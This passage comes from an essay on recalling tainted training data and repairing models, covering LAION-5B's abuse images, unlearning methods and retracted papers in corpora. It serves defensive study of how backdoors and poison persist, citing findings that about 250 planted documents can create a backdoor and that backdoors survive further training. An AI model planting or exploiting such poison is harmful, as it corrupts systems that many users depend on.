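LAION could withdraw its own files but could only ask others to delete or clean their copies. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central authority hosts the data. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded all the images would have illegal ones unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to exclude them.

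Models were even harder to recall. Thiel's report recommended that developers stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B "where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). One of these, Runway's Stable Diffusion 1.5, stayed on Hugging Face until the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, so it did not present the removal as a response to the report.

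By then the model had spread widely. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that people had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the previous month. It was still available on another site, Civitai, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai told the magazine it did not know what data the model was trained on. Other people then uploaded copies to Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one copy as a mirror of the withdrawn version.

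When one host removes models, users may upload them to another. 404 Media found that when Civitai announced in 2025 that it would ban models of real people, its users organised to save the models and uploaded many to Hugging Face.

### Repairing a trained model

A developer who discovers bad training data can retrain the model from scratch without it, which is expensive, or continue training the existing model on good data. The developer can also try machine unlearning, which means removing only what the model learned from the bad items. It is cheaper to leave the model as it is and block its bad answers.

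Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use "unlearning" too loosely. They would reserve the word for methods that produce nearly the same model as retraining without the unwanted data. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. The test therefore compares two distributions:

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ,

where L(Θ′) is the distribution of repaired models, L(Θ_R) is the distribution of retrained ones, and τ is the largest difference that the developer will accept.

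Under this definition, a repaired model should prefer the attacker's chosen company about as often as it would have without poison, which was 52.5% of the time for the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained. A model that refused to discuss either company would pass a test for biased answers alone, but it would be quite different from the retrained model and might still have the bias.

Unlearning works poorly on poisoned data in most tests. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tried eight methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method the exact list of poisoned examples, which a real developer would rarely have, but none removed the effects of every kind of poison.

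One of their tests can detect traces that do not affect the model's answers. They added a faint pattern of random noise, ξ, to some training examples, then asked each method to remove those examples' influence. For each one they calculated

I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖),

where ε is the typical size of the noise, g shows how the model's error changes as the original, noise-free example changes, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. If the model retains nothing of the noise, I averages about zero across the examples. A clearly positive average shows that some influence remains.

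How well unlearning works also depends on the amount of poison. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on a small image classifier that had trained on thousands of mislabelled pictures. Two methods preserved the model's ordinary accuracy, but the model still gave the false labels to nearly all the poisoned pictures. Another method preserved accuracy when removing 2,500 pictures but not when removing 5,000.

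*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports a more favourable case, a model that summarises text. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error. This method does the opposite for the examples that a detector has identified as poisoned:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α Σ ∇L,

where θₜ is the set of parameters at step t, ∇L is the direction in which the error on a poisoned example rises fastest, and α keeps each step small. The method takes at most 50 steps and goes back to an earlier version if the model's summaries get noticeably worse. For about 1,000 poisoned examples, the repair took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor and barely reduced the quality of the summaries.

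But *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, concludes that such methods often suppress knowledge without erasing it. The knowledge can return when someone rewords a prompt or fine-tunes the model on harmless data. Anyone testing a repair should therefore fine-tune the model a little further and check whether the poison's effect returns.

Even retraining works only if the developer has found enough of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, note that any poison left in the data can restore the backdoor in the new model. If someone planted 1,000 documents and the curator found 80% of them, 200 would remain. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few to create a simple backdoor and 250 were enough, so 200 might still be enough. Schoepf and Foster developed an unlearning method for developers who know only some of the poisoned examples. It reduced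 accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method.

Continued training on clean data is also an unreliable way to remove backdoors, since backdoors survived it in the experiments on AI agents. In the LAION case, developers mainly moved to new models. Stability AI, which paid for the computing power to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, told IEEE Spectrum that it had used filtered data for later versions.

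### Retracted papers in training data

Fraudulent images can end up in a training corpus and stay there after a journal has retracted the paper. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers that forms part of the Dolma corpus. About 12,200 of them, nearly a third, were in the collection. In a sample of 145, the corpus contained no mention of the retraction for 79%.

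The retraction notices cited duplicated or manipulated images for 17% of the matching papers, which would be about 2,100, and a paper mill or manipulated peer review for 22%. (A notice can give several reasons.) Investigators had found a problem with each of these papers and the journal had retracted it, yet the data still contained it.

An AI model made most of the judgements in Gracia's study, with little human checking, and Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measurement tool. The main count is probably still about right. The first check of the matching method failed, but in a second check on 150 new cases, 145 matches were correct.

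It is less clear whether retracted papers affect models' answers. Gracia tested five models on a different kind of error, mistakes in EU laws that the EU later corrected. Each model answered 59 questions without access to the documents. Of the 295 answers, 127 clearly followed one version of the law, and 57 of those (45%) followed the uncorrected one. But a language model trained on legal texts was no more likely to favor the errors than the model it was based on, so Gracia does not claim that the measured datasets caused the wrong answers.

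Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models, without web access, about 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. Only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers about the full text of other papers falsely reported a retraction. All three models correctly identified the same 14 retracted papers, though fewer than one would be expected by chance, so they had evidently learned about some retractions in training.

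The models often explained that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, so they may have relied on that text without using what they had learned in training. The results also don't show that the models treat the papers' findings as true. A direct test would be to train two models on corpora that differ only in whether they include the retracted papers, then ask both about findings reported only in those papers.

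Labels seem to help when attached to the text. The other papers in Thelwall's study accidentally included three whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", and the models recognised the retraction in eight of nine answers. When Gracia showed models the original and corrected versions of a law side by side, they chose the correct one 53% of the time, little better than chance. With a date and a label on each version, this rose to 93%. In both cases, the label was in the prompt, and Gracia did not test whether labels in the training data would have the same effect.

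### What a recall system would need

Public datasets need a way for people to report bad items, and for maintainers to tell everyone who has a copy. This would take at least five things, some of which already exist:

| Requirement | What exists now |
|---|---|
| A stable identifier for each item | LAION has a hash for each image, and FineWeb gives each page's address and crawl date |
| A version history | Hugging Face keeps numbered revisions of datasets |
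| A place to report problems | Hugging Face has public threads for reports |
| A duty to answer | Some laws require deletion of certain material, but none of these hosts is known to promise an answer about suspected poison |
| Notice to people with copies | LAION asks new users for their affiliation, but gave its 2023 warning on its website |

Version histories can work against a recall. Gracia could specify which revision of each dataset the study had measured, which lets others repeat the work. But someone who keeps using an old revision to make their work repeatable will not receive later corrections. Journals leave a retracted paper online with a notice attached. A dataset host could likewise keep a faulty revision available to researchers but make them acknowledge a warning before downloading it.

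Hugging Face's thread *Legal issue(s)* shows how public reporting can work. Stability AI had asked for a model published by Runway to be removed. Hugging Face marked the model's page as disputed, asked both companies to respond in public and closed the thread after Stability AI withdrew its request. Reports of suspected poisoning would sometimes need to begin in private, so that maintainers could act before others exploited the problem. A publication deadline would stop maintainers from ignoring a report.

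Reports should let other people check the reasoning. Markovic and colleagues have built a public database for concerns about clinical trials, with 140 assessments of 95 papers so far. It records the evidence, the question each reviewer was answering and the reviewer's conclusion in a form that software can read. Several people can assess the same paper and disagree. A similar record for datasets could link each report to the hash of the item concerned and to the dataset revisions that contain that item.

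Maintainers would also need a legal or contractual duty to respond. After speaking to the data protection commissioner in Hamburg, LAION (2023) said that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of the abuse images. That law would not normally cover a false claim about a medicine or an aircraft maker. For such material, a host could require maintainers, as a condition of publishing a dataset, to acknowledge reports and give reasons for their decisions.

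Notifying users is the hardest requirement to meet, because people copy datasets and pass them on. Re-LAION-5B is available only to people who give their affiliation and agree to its terms, so LAION should have at least a partial list of users to warn. But a warning about a dataset won't reach the users of a model unless the model's developer has recorded which revision of the dataset it was trained on. Without that record, a site that hosts the model can't tell whether a recall applies to it, as Civitai's answer about Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows.
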